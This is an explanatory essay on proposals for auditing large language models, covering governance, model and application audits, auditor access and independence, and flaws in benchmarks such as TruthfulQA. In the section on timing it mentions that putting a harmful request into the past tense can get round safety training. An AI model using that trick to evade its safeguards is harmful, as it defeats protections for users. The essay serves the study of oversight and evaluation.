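# Third-party audits and structured access for large language models: the proposals of 2022 and 2023 and what became of them

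## What an outside audit of a language model is

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. People use it to answer questions, write code, translate and summarise. An outside audit of a language model is an examination by people who do not work for the company that built it. They gather evidence about the model, the company or a product that contains the model, judge that evidence, and report to people with an interest in the result. Auditing has a long history in financial accounting and worker safety. In 2022 and 2023, as language models moved from research laboratories into general use, researchers and governments proposed several plans for auditing them.

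### Audits, tests and certificates

*Auditing Large Language Models*, a 2023 proposal by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, defines an audit broadly as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it, and reporting the result to the people concerned. The entity can be software, an organisation or a process. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), from the international standards body ISO, adds the condition that the auditor measures the evidence against criteria, meaning a set of policies or requirements. This condition was hard to meet for language models because hardly any agreed criteria existed in 2022.

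People often confuse audits with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is inexpensive to repeat and makes two models easy to compare. But its writers decide in advance which harms, attacks and settings it covers, as *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out, and a model can score well while failing in areas they didn't think to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

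Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, usually with inputs written to draw out an unsafe answer. One success proves that the failure exists, but a clean record is weaker evidence, especially when the harm is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every hundred of the prompts a tester tries, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent prompts is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. If the rate is one in a million, the same test will come back clean 99.9% of the time, so a clean result barely helps the tester distinguish the model from a perfectly safe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how rare a harm can be before a clean result stops being informative. The benchmarks in the eight evaluation suites Kaur checked were large enough for common harms but several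 orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists benchmarks and qualitative testing as parts of an audit, alongside analysis of the developer's methods. The rest of the work requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which tests are relevant to the question, check that the testers ran them properly, and take responsibility for a conclusion.

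Certification is narrower than auditing. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes it as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A certificate is therefore one possible result of an audit, and a list of faults is another. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses a broader term, assurance, for all the ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that an auditing firm is competent and impartial.

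### Who does the auditing

Auditors sort their work by the auditor's relation to the auditee, the company under examination. The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020):

- In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or its own product. A developer's internal safety team does this. So does an outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control.
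- In a second-party audit, somebody with a user's interest does the examining, such as a hospital that checks a model before buying it.
- In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

The AI literature does not apply these terms consistently. ISO/IEC gives regulators as an example of a second party, while ISO counts government agencies as third parties. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) also counts them as third parties, and its examples of third-party work include the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. The paper also notes that investigations by journalists, academics and campaigners do not conventionally count as audits, although these investigations had uncovered many of the best-known failures of algorithms. "External evaluator" is the safer term for anyone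 outside the company who tests a model.

A third-party auditor is not necessarily independent of the company it audits. One of Raji and colleagues' examples of "ostensibly independent parties" is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook itself chose in 2018 to assess how its entry into Myanmar affected human rights. Raji and colleagues therefore call auditors "external" only if they are neither employed by nor under contract to the company they examine, and observe that a hired consultant may pass as a third party without being external in this sense. Another of their examples is the hiring-software company HireVue, which engaged the consultancy ORCAA to audit it and then controlled how the results were made public. Conflicting reports followed.

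ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another body's control, and impartiality as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An auditing firm can be independent without being impartial, because even if no other body controls it, it may want its contract renewed.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), on the algorithms that choose what people see on large platforms, observes that a company's own auditors can read internal documents and data but their independence is open to doubt, while third parties may have only public data to work with. Much of the argument over auditing language models comes from trying to combine an insider's access with an outsider's independence in one audit.

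### What the auditor looks for, and when

A compliance audit checks a company or system against an existing rule. A risk audit is an open-ended investigation of how a system works and what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues argue that compliance audits alone could not give adequate assurance about language models, because standards and regulations had yet to emerge and a rule written for one sector would not cover most of a model's uses. Risk audits don't depend on such rules, but without an agreed standard, two competent auditors can disagree about whether the same evidence is acceptable, and a company can more easily dispute a bad result.

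An audit before release can prevent harm and show the companies that build on the model what it is unfit for. But it can miss problems that few people would think to test for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get round a model's safety training. Audits after release catch some of what earlier ones missed, and may be done once, at intervals or continuously. Findings from one-off and periodic audits go out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

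### What the auditor may see

How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on access. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and adds new ones, including "outside-the-box". Some of these terms refer to access to a model's weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training. Activations are the values it computes internally while handling a particular input. Gradients measure how the result would shift if a weight, an activation or the input changed slightly.

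| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test sets; attacks written by hand or found by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Attacks computed from gradients; study of the model's internal workings; retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
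| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, results of the developer's own tests | Checks on data and methods; better-aimed tests |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor with black-box access can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. Different answers reveal a fault, but matching answers don't rule one out, because the next question might still expose it. An auditor with white-box access can also train a classifier on the model's internal activity to tell the two users apart. If the classifier fails, that is much stronger evidence than matching answers that the model will not pander to their politics.

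A developer can give an auditor white-box access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis indirectly, for instance through a special interface, but cannot copy the model.

Older schemes put all kinds of access on one scale. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula et al., 2021) sets out seven levels, from "process access", where the auditor works from checklists and never touches the algorithm, up to white-box access. Treating outside-the-box access separately is an improvement, because in practice an auditor may have a model's weights but know nothing about its training data, or may read every internal report but be unable to query the model.

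Auditors can also learn from the developer's staff, who can explain what the documents leave out. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its employees, documents and internal systems much like an employee's. Such access is still unusual. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, most outside evaluations consisted of testing a model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another.

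### Why one algorithm, one audit stopped working

Before language models, an AI audit typically covered one system designed for a single task. Mökander and colleagues give recruitment, online search and medical diagnosis as examples. The auditor of a program that ranks job applicants knows what the program is for and whom it affects, and can compare how it treats men and women.

Language models do not fit this pattern, because companies make and use them in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, a developer trains the model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet, and the model learns general patterns of language without anyone labelling examples. In the second, someone, often a different company, adapts the model to a task, either by training it further on a much smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) or by putting instructions and examples into the prompt. Thousands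 of companies may do this, so the same model might draft a bank's letters and tutor schoolchildren.

An auditor who examines a language model after it is trained but before it is built into a product cannot ask what it is for, because it has no single purpose yet, or measure its effects on people, because nobody is using it. The list of its abilities is also incomplete. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall performance will improve with more data and computing power, but performance on a particular task can improve suddenly and without warning. An auditor who examines the finished product may be unable to see the training data or the choices the original developer made. When the product does harm, it is also unclear whether the original developer or the company that built the product is responsible.

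Mökander and colleagues argue against auditing only the finished products, because some faults, such as those in the choice of training data, are best dealt with at the source. This seems right as far as it goes, since every company that builds on a shared model inherits its faults, and most can do little about them. They propose linking audits of the company, the model and the product.

### The situation in early 2022

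Almost none of this existed for language models at the start of 2022. OpenAI offered its best-known model, GPT-3, only through an interface it controlled. Some other developers released their models for anyone to download and change, and others released none.

Algorithm audits already existed, and most of the prominent ones concerned bias. The best known was Gender Shades, an outside study of facial recognition. Raji and colleagues write that the US government's regular tests of face recognition software had failed to measure differences between demographic groups until Gender Shades appeared. Later figures showed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Although outsiders had found a problem that official testers missed, the policy proposals of the time mostly relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and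 control themselves. Raji and colleagues also compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. All of those systems gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outsiders studying AI products had to struggle to get.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, no law required the developer of a language model to give an outside auditor access. ChatGPT drew more than 100 million users within two months, which made the lack of such a law much harder to ignore. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) records later legal duties to use third-party auditors in other areas, starting in 2023 for automated hiring tools in New York City and in 2024 for the largest online platforms and search engines in the European Union.

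The main proposals and inquiries came in this order:

- **January 2022:** Toby Shevlane argues for structured access, in which people use or study a model through a controlled interface and never receive the model itself.
- **June 2022:** Raji and colleagues propose a system of third-party audits in which the audited company does not control the auditor.
- **December 2022:** The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, reports on what keeps companies from using AI assurance.
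- **February 2023:** Mökander and colleagues publish their plan for linked audits.
- **April 2023:** The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, asks the public how to hold AI developers to account. Its report follows in March 2024.
- **October 2023:** Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager set out what kinds of access outside researchers need.
- **November 2023:** Markus Anderljung and colleagues call for outside scrutiny throughout a model's life.

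Nearly everyone on this list wanted more outside checking, but they differed over who should run the tests, judge the results, pay for the work, and hear what the testers found. Mökander and colleagues leave the choice of auditor out of their plan and rely on developers to cooperate. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be worse than none if the company chooses the auditor, sets the auditor's pay and controls the auditor's access, because the company can use a favourable report to cover up deeper failures.

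## The case for three linked audits: company, model and application

Mökander and colleagues published a plan for three linked audits in February 2023. A governance audit examines the company that develops a language model, including its procedures, risk management and division of responsibilities. A model audit tests the model after its initial training but before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as a chatbot for patients. Each auditor relies partly on the findings of the other two, and Mökander and colleagues argue that the audits give real assurance only if somebody coordinates them.

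To design the plan, they reviewed 126 documents on AI auditing. They searched five research databases and then followed citations, which led them to procedures written by companies, industry associations and governments. From these they listed the ways audits differ, such as whether they take place before or after release. They compared the list with the problems that language models pose and looked for the smallest set of audits that would cover those problems at a justifiable cost. They then revised the draft using more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, policymakers and AI developers. They did not try the audits on a company, so the plan is based on earlier research and expert opinion.

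### Seven claims about what an audit needs

The plan follows from seven claims, the first of which is that auditors of a language model must look for risks that no rule covers, as well as check compliance. The DRCF, a forum through which several British regulators work together, had been more pessimistic about auditing without agreed rules. It wrote in a 2022 discussion paper that "an audit without commonly agreed standards cannot provide assurance, only advice". The regulators have a point, because a developer can use an auditor's advice to fix a fault, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a product needs to know what standard the product met.

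Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors must be independent third parties, because a company's own auditors may collude with management, and managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. They expect these pressures to be worst where competition is fierce and the technology is improving fast, as it is with language models. But outside auditors may be unable to get the evidence they need, since some models are available only through an API and others are not available at all. Mökander and colleagues therefore also argue that the developer must give the auditors access and share what it knows.

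Mökander and colleagues contrast cooperative audits with adversarial ones, in which outsiders test a system without the company's help. Adversarial audits can expose harm, but auditors who want to show that a model is safe enough need resources and technical knowledge that the developer is best placed to supply. Mökander and colleagues cite earlier research in favour of cooperation but concede that people may reasonably doubt how independent a cooperative auditor can remain.

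Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors must examine both the company and the technology. Some faults are best dealt with inside the company, but auditors cannot predict everything that will happen once people use a product just by reviewing the company's procedures. They also argue that audits of the technology need substantial redesign, because a newly trained model has no set purpose and no users yet. Auditors should therefore test the model itself and tell the companies that build on it about its limitations. Mökander and colleagues present this model audit as their main addition to existing practice, since governance and application audits were already common in software engineering.

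The remaining claim is that some auditing must continue after release. A model may have unexpected abilities, and some systems keep learning from new data, so auditors cannot rely on a single inspection for long.

### How much each auditor must see

Mökander and colleagues describe the access each auditor needs using a seven-level scale devised by the computer scientist Adriano Koshiyama and others, and set out in *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024). Access accumulates from level 2 upwards. The right-hand column shows where the three audits fall. Mökander and colleagues do not give the model auditor's access a number, but their description fits levels 5 and 6.

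| Level | What the auditor gets | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Checklists and information about development, but no use of the model | |
| 2. Model access ("black-box") | Sends invented inputs and sees the outputs | Application |
| 3. Input access | The input data from training | Application, in some cases |
| 4. Outcome access ("grey-box") | The correct results, to compare with the model's predictions | |
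| 5. Parameter control | The ability to change the model's parameters | Model |
| 6. Learning goal | The training procedure and its objective | Model |
| 7. White-box | Every detail of the model, including its architecture | Governance |

For Mökander and colleagues, the top level of access includes more than white-box access usually does. They want the governance auditor to be able to visit the developer's premises, read its documents and talk to its staff, which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box access. Most of a governance auditor's work concerns documents and people, but putting every kind of access on one scale makes it look as if governance auditors need the model's weights more than anyone else.

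A greater difficulty is that Koshiyama and colleagues consider the top level of access better suited to internal auditors or in-house consultants, because an outsider would need agreements on confidentiality, data and intellectual property. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that burden but reply that outside auditors of company IT systems already get full access to the relevant records. Audit laws have required much less access. According to Koshiyama and colleagues, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires only process access, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires outcome access.

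### What each audit involves

The governance auditor checks whether the developer's management and quality controls can catch the risks particular to language models. In-house specialists may miss serious flaws because they tend to look for confirmation that their methods work. The auditor also creates an audit trail, a chronological record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, data and tests. Much of this can go into a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose and limits.

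The auditor then maps who is responsible for what, so that a failure can be traced to whoever should have prevented it. Mökander and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the Gender Shades study, which found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies improved their software soon after the results came out, and could apparently have done so earlier with better risk management.

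The full governance report goes to the developer's managers and directors, who decide how to respond and usually keep it private. The auditor can prepare selected evidence for companies that plan to build on the model and for law enforcers, who may want proof that the developer has met a legal duty.

Model auditors have to work without knowing what the model will be for. They can inspect features that do not depend on its use, such as gaps in the training data, although very large datasets are expensive and difficult to examine. They can also test the model on a range of likely uses and combine the results, which Mökander and colleagues expect to be more fruitful. They recommend testing qualities that relate to a known social or ethical risk, carry over into products and are measurable with existing tools. Their four examples are:

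- Performance, meaning how well the model does on a variety of tasks. They mention GLUE, which combines scores on several language tasks into one number, the harder SuperGLUE, and BIG-bench, a collection that includes tasks beyond the models of the time.
- Robustness, meaning how well the model copes with unusual or hostile inputs. AdvGLUE measures this with attacks on several kinds of language task.
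- Information security, meaning how hard it is to extract training data, such as names and social security numbers, from the model. A measure called exposure estimates how far a model has memorised rare passages, but the auditor needs the training data to calculate it.
- Truthfulness, meaning how far the model's answers in general are true. The suggested test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health and politics.

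The results go first to the developer, which can use them to retrain the model and decide which uses to forbid in its licence. Companies that build on the model receive an account of what it can and cannot do.

An application audit has two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks that the product's purpose is legal, ethical and within the uses the developer intended. If the purpose is unlawful, the product should not go on sale, however well it works. In the impact audit, the auditor examines only the product's effects on its users, other groups and the environment, regardless of its purpose. Before release, the auditor can test the product in a sandbox, an artificial setting that imitates the real one. After release, the auditor can review the outputs at intervals or install software that raises an alarm when they go outside set limits. Interviews with users can reveal problems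 that the outputs alone would not show.

Some harms are easier to judge in a product than in a model. The same expression may be harmless in one setting and offensive in another, and training a model to avoid toxic language can suppress writing by or about marginalised groups. But it is often hard to prove that a product caused a particular effect. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024), which extends the plan to systems that produce images, sound and other content, cites the long struggle to establish whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms cause polarisation. The 2023 plan calls for the results of application audits to be public, at least in summary, to give companies a reason to correct what they did wrong.

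### How the audits fit together

The 2024 version by Mökander and colleagues includes a diagram of the information that passes between the audits:

| From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Model audit | Training data, access to the model, the developer's testing procedures |
| Governance audit | Application audit | Intended and prohibited uses |
| Model audit | Governance and application audits | The model's characteristics and limitations |
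| Application audit | Model audit | Logs of the product's outputs, data about its surroundings |
| Application audit | Governance audit | Reports on its impact, analyses of failures |

An invented example shows why the links between the audits matter. A developer called Northmoor trains a language model, and a software firm uses it to build a chatbot for a clinic. Patients type in their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them whether to go to hospital, book an appointment or rest at home.

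The governance auditor finds that Northmoor permits medical uses "with human supervision" but has never defined supervision. The model auditor knows nothing about the clinic but tests medicine as a likely use, giving the model descriptions of medical emergencies, some in fluent English and some in learners' English. The model misses 2% of the emergencies described in fluent English and 10% of the others. Northmoor adds this limitation to the model card.

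An overall score could have hidden the problem. Suppose the clinic receives 200 emergency messages a month, 40 of them from people still learning English. The chatbot will miss about three emergencies among the 160 fluent messages and four among the other 40. Its overall miss rate is below 4%, but more than half of the missed emergencies come from people still learning English, who sent only a fifth of the messages.

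The application auditor, who has read the model card, asks the software firm what it has done about the limitation. The firm has done nothing, so it arranges for a nurse to read any message that appears to come from someone who is not fluent. The clinic then starts using the chatbot. After a few months, the logs show that this works except for very short messages, which contain too little text to judge fluency. The application auditor passes the logs to Northmoor so that it can improve the model.

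At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether anyone at Northmoor has used the logs and finds them in an inbox that nobody is responsible for. No test of the model would have revealed this fault, and Northmoor will learn nothing from the clinic's experience until somebody corrects it.

The three auditors in this example can work for different organisations. The governance auditor needs to understand how companies work, the model auditor needs technical expertise, and the application auditor needs medical knowledge. Mökander and colleagues suggest using existing institutions where possible. New medical devices already have to pass tests before they go on sale, so the application audit of a device that contains a language model could become part of that process. They list five possible kinds of auditor for the audits in general, from private firms to an international organisation,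 but don't choose between them.

### Which audits would be compulsory

Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for every company that develops and distributes language models. They want application audits only in selected cases, but they do not say how to choose those cases. Some selection is hard to avoid because there are so many applications.

This choice weakens the plan, because the continuous monitoring that Mökander and colleagues consider essential is part of the application audit. A developer could pass both compulsory audits without any outsider checking what its model did after release. The governance auditor would confirm that the developer had a plan for monitoring, but the Northmoor example shows that such a plan can mean little. As a partial remedy, Mökander and colleagues suggest that a developer could refuse access to its model unless the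 customer agreed to an application audit. That would work best for models that customers reach through the developer's own interface, though they admit in the 2024 version that a developer might lose some customers by insisting on it.

### Whether the tests measure what they claim

The results of a model audit are useful only if its tests measure the qualities they are supposed to measure, a property researchers call construct validity. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to achieve for qualities such as truthfulness and robustness. They warn that a model with a high score on TruthfulQA may still be untruthful in a specialised field. A clinic, for example, could not rely on the score to judge whether a model is truthful about medicine.

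Later research has found faults in TruthfulQA that are unrelated to specialised fields. The test asks about common misconceptions. In the original multiple-choice version, a program could often find the right answer without seeing the question, for instance by picking the odd one out. The test's creators responded in 2025 with a version that offers one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six superficial features of the new version's 790 answer pairs, such as the length of the answers and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, the classifier identified the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negative words helped most, probably because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial. A language model could use the same pattern to score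 higher without being more truthful.

Models may also score higher on TruthfulQA because they have memorized its questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, found 47% of a sample of TruthfulQA questions online, where developers may have collected them as training data. According to *HalluLens* (2025), some of the answers that TruthfulQA counts as correct are wrong or out of date, so a truthful model can lose marks.

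Researchers still use the test. *TriEval* (2026) calls it one of the most reliable benchmarks for factual accuracy, but gives an example that suggests more caution. The researchers asked a model what CERN did in 2012 and told it to reply with one letter. The model correctly chose the discovery of the Higgs boson but explained its choice in a sentence, so they marked the reply as a failure. In that case the test measured whether the model followed formatting instructions.

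Safety benchmarks other than TruthfulQA have problems too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same quality should usually rank models similarly, but the rankings from safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly. Each test may still be sound, because two tests of bias may look at different kinds of bias, but an auditor could reach a different verdict on the same model by choosing a different test. When BBQ, a test of bias, was scored by accuracy, its rankings resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that developers report when they release a commercial model.

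Many benchmark creators do not check for such problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of all the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

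Mökander and colleagues answer that society cannot wait for philosophers to agree on what truth is. They argue that courts settle disputes about truth every day with workable definitions, and that auditors can improve theirs in the same way. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks measuring truthfulness is impossible, but it is less convincing as a defence of benchmarks, because a court considers the facts of each case and a benchmark applies the same scoring rule to every answer. The 2024 version leaves truthfulness out of its examples for the model audit. In it, Mökander and colleagues question what a score of 7 out of 10 for robustness would mean, and warn that companies may train their models to do well on any measure that auditors widely adopt.

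Some of the 2023 benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and BIG-bench, have also become too easy to test what the best models can do. Mökander and colleagues already knew that models had quickly caught up with non-expert humans on tests such as GLUE. Models had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE by 2021, and the BIG-bench tasks that were once out of reach no longer challenge the leading models. Namjoo and colleagues note that current models come close to the human score on the 2025 version of TruthfulQA, so it has little room left to distinguish between them.

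Mökander and colleagues offered these benchmarks as examples. The three layers do not depend on them, and the reasons for examining the company, the model and the product separately still apply. But new tests will not automatically be more valid. For now, model auditors can do more by finding specific faults, such as the chatbot's trouble with learners' English, than by giving a model an overall mark for truthfulness or safety.

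### Open models and harms that audits cannot reach

The plan works best when a few companies train the models and control access to them. Anyone can download an openly released model, train it further and upload the result, so there may soon be many versions. Mökander and colleagues recognise that this makes it hard to say when to audit, and the 2024 version of their paper adds the question of which model versions to audit. An audit of the original would still reveal faults that the altered versions are likely to inherit, but it would not show what further training had added or removed. The original developer also could not stop people from using its model in unaudited products.

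Personalised models raise a similar difficulty even when the developer keeps control. If every user has a slightly different version, one model audit cannot cover them all. Governance audits would also become less practical if training a capable model became cheap enough for many small organisations. In the 2024 version, Mökander and colleagues list the speed of change as a separate limitation. They expect systems to become more autonomous, which makes failures harder to predict, and conclude that auditors will have to keep revising their procedures.

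Some harms would remain even if every audit worked perfectly. A model that translates well may put translators out of work, and an auditor looking for faults will find none, because the harm comes from the model working as intended. Making the model worse would be a poor solution, and Mökander and colleagues argue that society should deal with such effects through political and social reform. Audits can reduce deliberate misuse but not eliminate it, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the developer missed.

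The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that audits risk entrenching the technology industry's power and distracting from structural change, and that they place most of the burden of holding companies to account on those with the fewest resources. This criticism is aimed at audits in general rather than the three-layer plan, and Mökander and colleagues agree that audits should complement other reforms. But under their plan, auditors can only recommend changes to how a company builds and sells a model, and the company still decides whether to build it.

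## The case for auditors the company does not control

Mökander and colleagues left open who should do the auditing, which is the main subject of the 2022 paper by Raji and colleagues. That paper starts from the biased algorithms that journalists, academics and other outsiders had exposed in tenant screening, online advertising, hiring, child welfare and criminal justice. Lawsuits and congressional hearings followed, and some companies withdrew or redesigned their products. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) describes one of the best-known cases, in which ProPublica reporters examined a program sold by Northpointe that scored how likely defendants were to reoffend. The program wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a later study of why organisations abandon harmful algorithms,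 found that large audits aimed at a particular algorithm were highly effective in getting organisations to abandon it, although critics often struggled to get realistic data.

Policymakers were mostly counting on the companies rather than on outside auditors. Raji and colleagues find this assumption in the European Union's data protection law, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act in the United States, and various state and city proposals. Some observers approved, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who suggested that audits modelled on environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting might work better than regulation. Raji and colleagues see ESG reporting as a warning, because it covers so many topics, from global warming to executive pay, that a company can get a certificate without changing much. Eccles and others found in 2012 that companies' climate disclosures ranged from detailed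 figures to stock phrases, and that some companies disclosed nothing, despite official guidance.

### What internal audits miss

Raji and colleagues first complain that the rules for internal audits concentrate on form. British data protection guidance, for example, specified in detail which graphs and calculations a company should produce. An insider can easily follow such instructions, but an outsider without access to the company cannot.

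Internal auditors also tend to look at what matters to customers and regulators. A company that makes software for the police will naturally attend to what officers want, though the people they police may want something else. Auditors may also prefer problems they can measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked.

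Internal auditors can also face conflicts of interest. Raji and colleagues write that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

Proposals that allowed outsiders usually allowed only a few kinds. The EU's Digital Services Act reserved outside access for academic researchers, and other plans relied on understaffed government agencies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already approving medical devices that used AI, but it largely deferred to the makers' own tests, which used limited, historical data.

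Internal audits can still be useful, and Raji and colleagues say only that society cannot rely on them alone. In 2018, for example, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But the public rarely hears about such reviews, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) observes that they depend on the goodwill of the organisation that carries them out.

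### Five features of an audit scheme

To find out what a better system might look like, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, nearly all of them American and most of them unrelated to AI. They describe each one by five features:

- **Target and scope:** how somebody decides which companies or products to audit, and what question the auditor has to answer.
- **Independence:** who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must move on to other clients after a time.
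- **Privileges:** what the auditor may see, and what protects the auditor from retaliation.
- **Professional standards:** what training, accreditation and methods the auditor needs.
- **Action after the audit:** whether anyone has to correct the faults, and who learns about them.

Four of the schemes show how much these features vary:

| | Company accounts | Medical devices | Children's products | Nursing homes |
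|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | All public companies, every year | Chosen by risk | All toys for children aged 12 or under | All homes in two federal health programmes, every year |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The company | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The regulator |
| Auditor | Private firm | Private body | Private laboratory | State inspectors |
| What the auditor sees | Premises, financial statements, governance | Premises and documents | The product, in laboratory tests | Premises, clinical records, interviews |
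| Auditor needs accreditation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditor must rotate | Yes | No | No | No |

Ten of the 13 are third-party schemes. In six of those ten, the auditee chooses and pays a private auditor, and all six require the auditor to have accreditation. Government inspectors run the other four. Only four of the 13 schemes have to make their findings public. (Raji and colleagues do not count company accounts among the four, although anyone can look up the audit reports in a government database.)

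Their central claim is that a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor examines and sees, and has to do little about the findings. They make this claim about the combination of these conditions. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but those audits still have some value because the law and professional standards limit what the company can control. AI audits had almost none of these limits in 2022. Even in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers who showed outsiders confidential information usually did so under individually negotiated contracts and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

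### What auditors said about their own work

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures, and sent a survey to contacts at all the organisations. They received 152 replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. The study calls auditors third-party only if they have no contract with the company they audit, and counts hired contractors as second-party.

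The auditors' main complaint was that companies could ignore them. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 65% had no commitment from the company to deal with the problems they found, and 53% could not require changes before the system went into use. Most (80%) had recommended changes that the company never made. No internal auditor reported lacking the necessary data or technical access, but 58% of the contractors and half of the independent auditors did.

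Outsiders could check very little of this work. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven sent some documentation, and four of those included results. Several auditors cited confidentiality agreements as the reason for not sharing more. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools, so even published results would have been hard to compare.

The figures for each type of auditor are rough, because only 12 internal auditors, 16 contractors and 11 independent auditors took part. Most of the replies came from the United States. But the finding about ignored recommendations comes from the whole group of auditors and is large enough to take seriously. It suggests that independence will achieve little if no one has to act on the audit.

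### The institutions Raji and colleagues recommend

#### A national incident reporting system

People harmed by an algorithm often have no better option than to complain on social media or find an interested journalist. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system that would collect complaints and help regulators decide what to audit first. If a product attracted repeated complaints, regulators could pay outside auditors to investigate it, either under contract or through bounties for finding faults.

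The idea of using complaints to decide what to audit comes from medicine and aviation, and there is some evidence that it works. Complaints about nursing homes predict how the homes will do at their next inspection, and reports to the US vaccine database predict real safety problems. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as damaged streets, so a regulator who simply counted complaints would send auditors to the wrong places. People also cannot complain about an algorithm they do not know exists, so Raji and colleagues want organisations to disclose which ones they use.

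Once regulators have a target, they need to give the auditor a more precise question than "Is there bias?" Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, because an auditor can answer that and a court can act on the answer.

#### An audit oversight board

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to stop auditors from going easy on the companies they examine. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board, which is a non-profit. Accounting firms that audit public companies must register with the board, follow its auditing standards and let it inspect their work.

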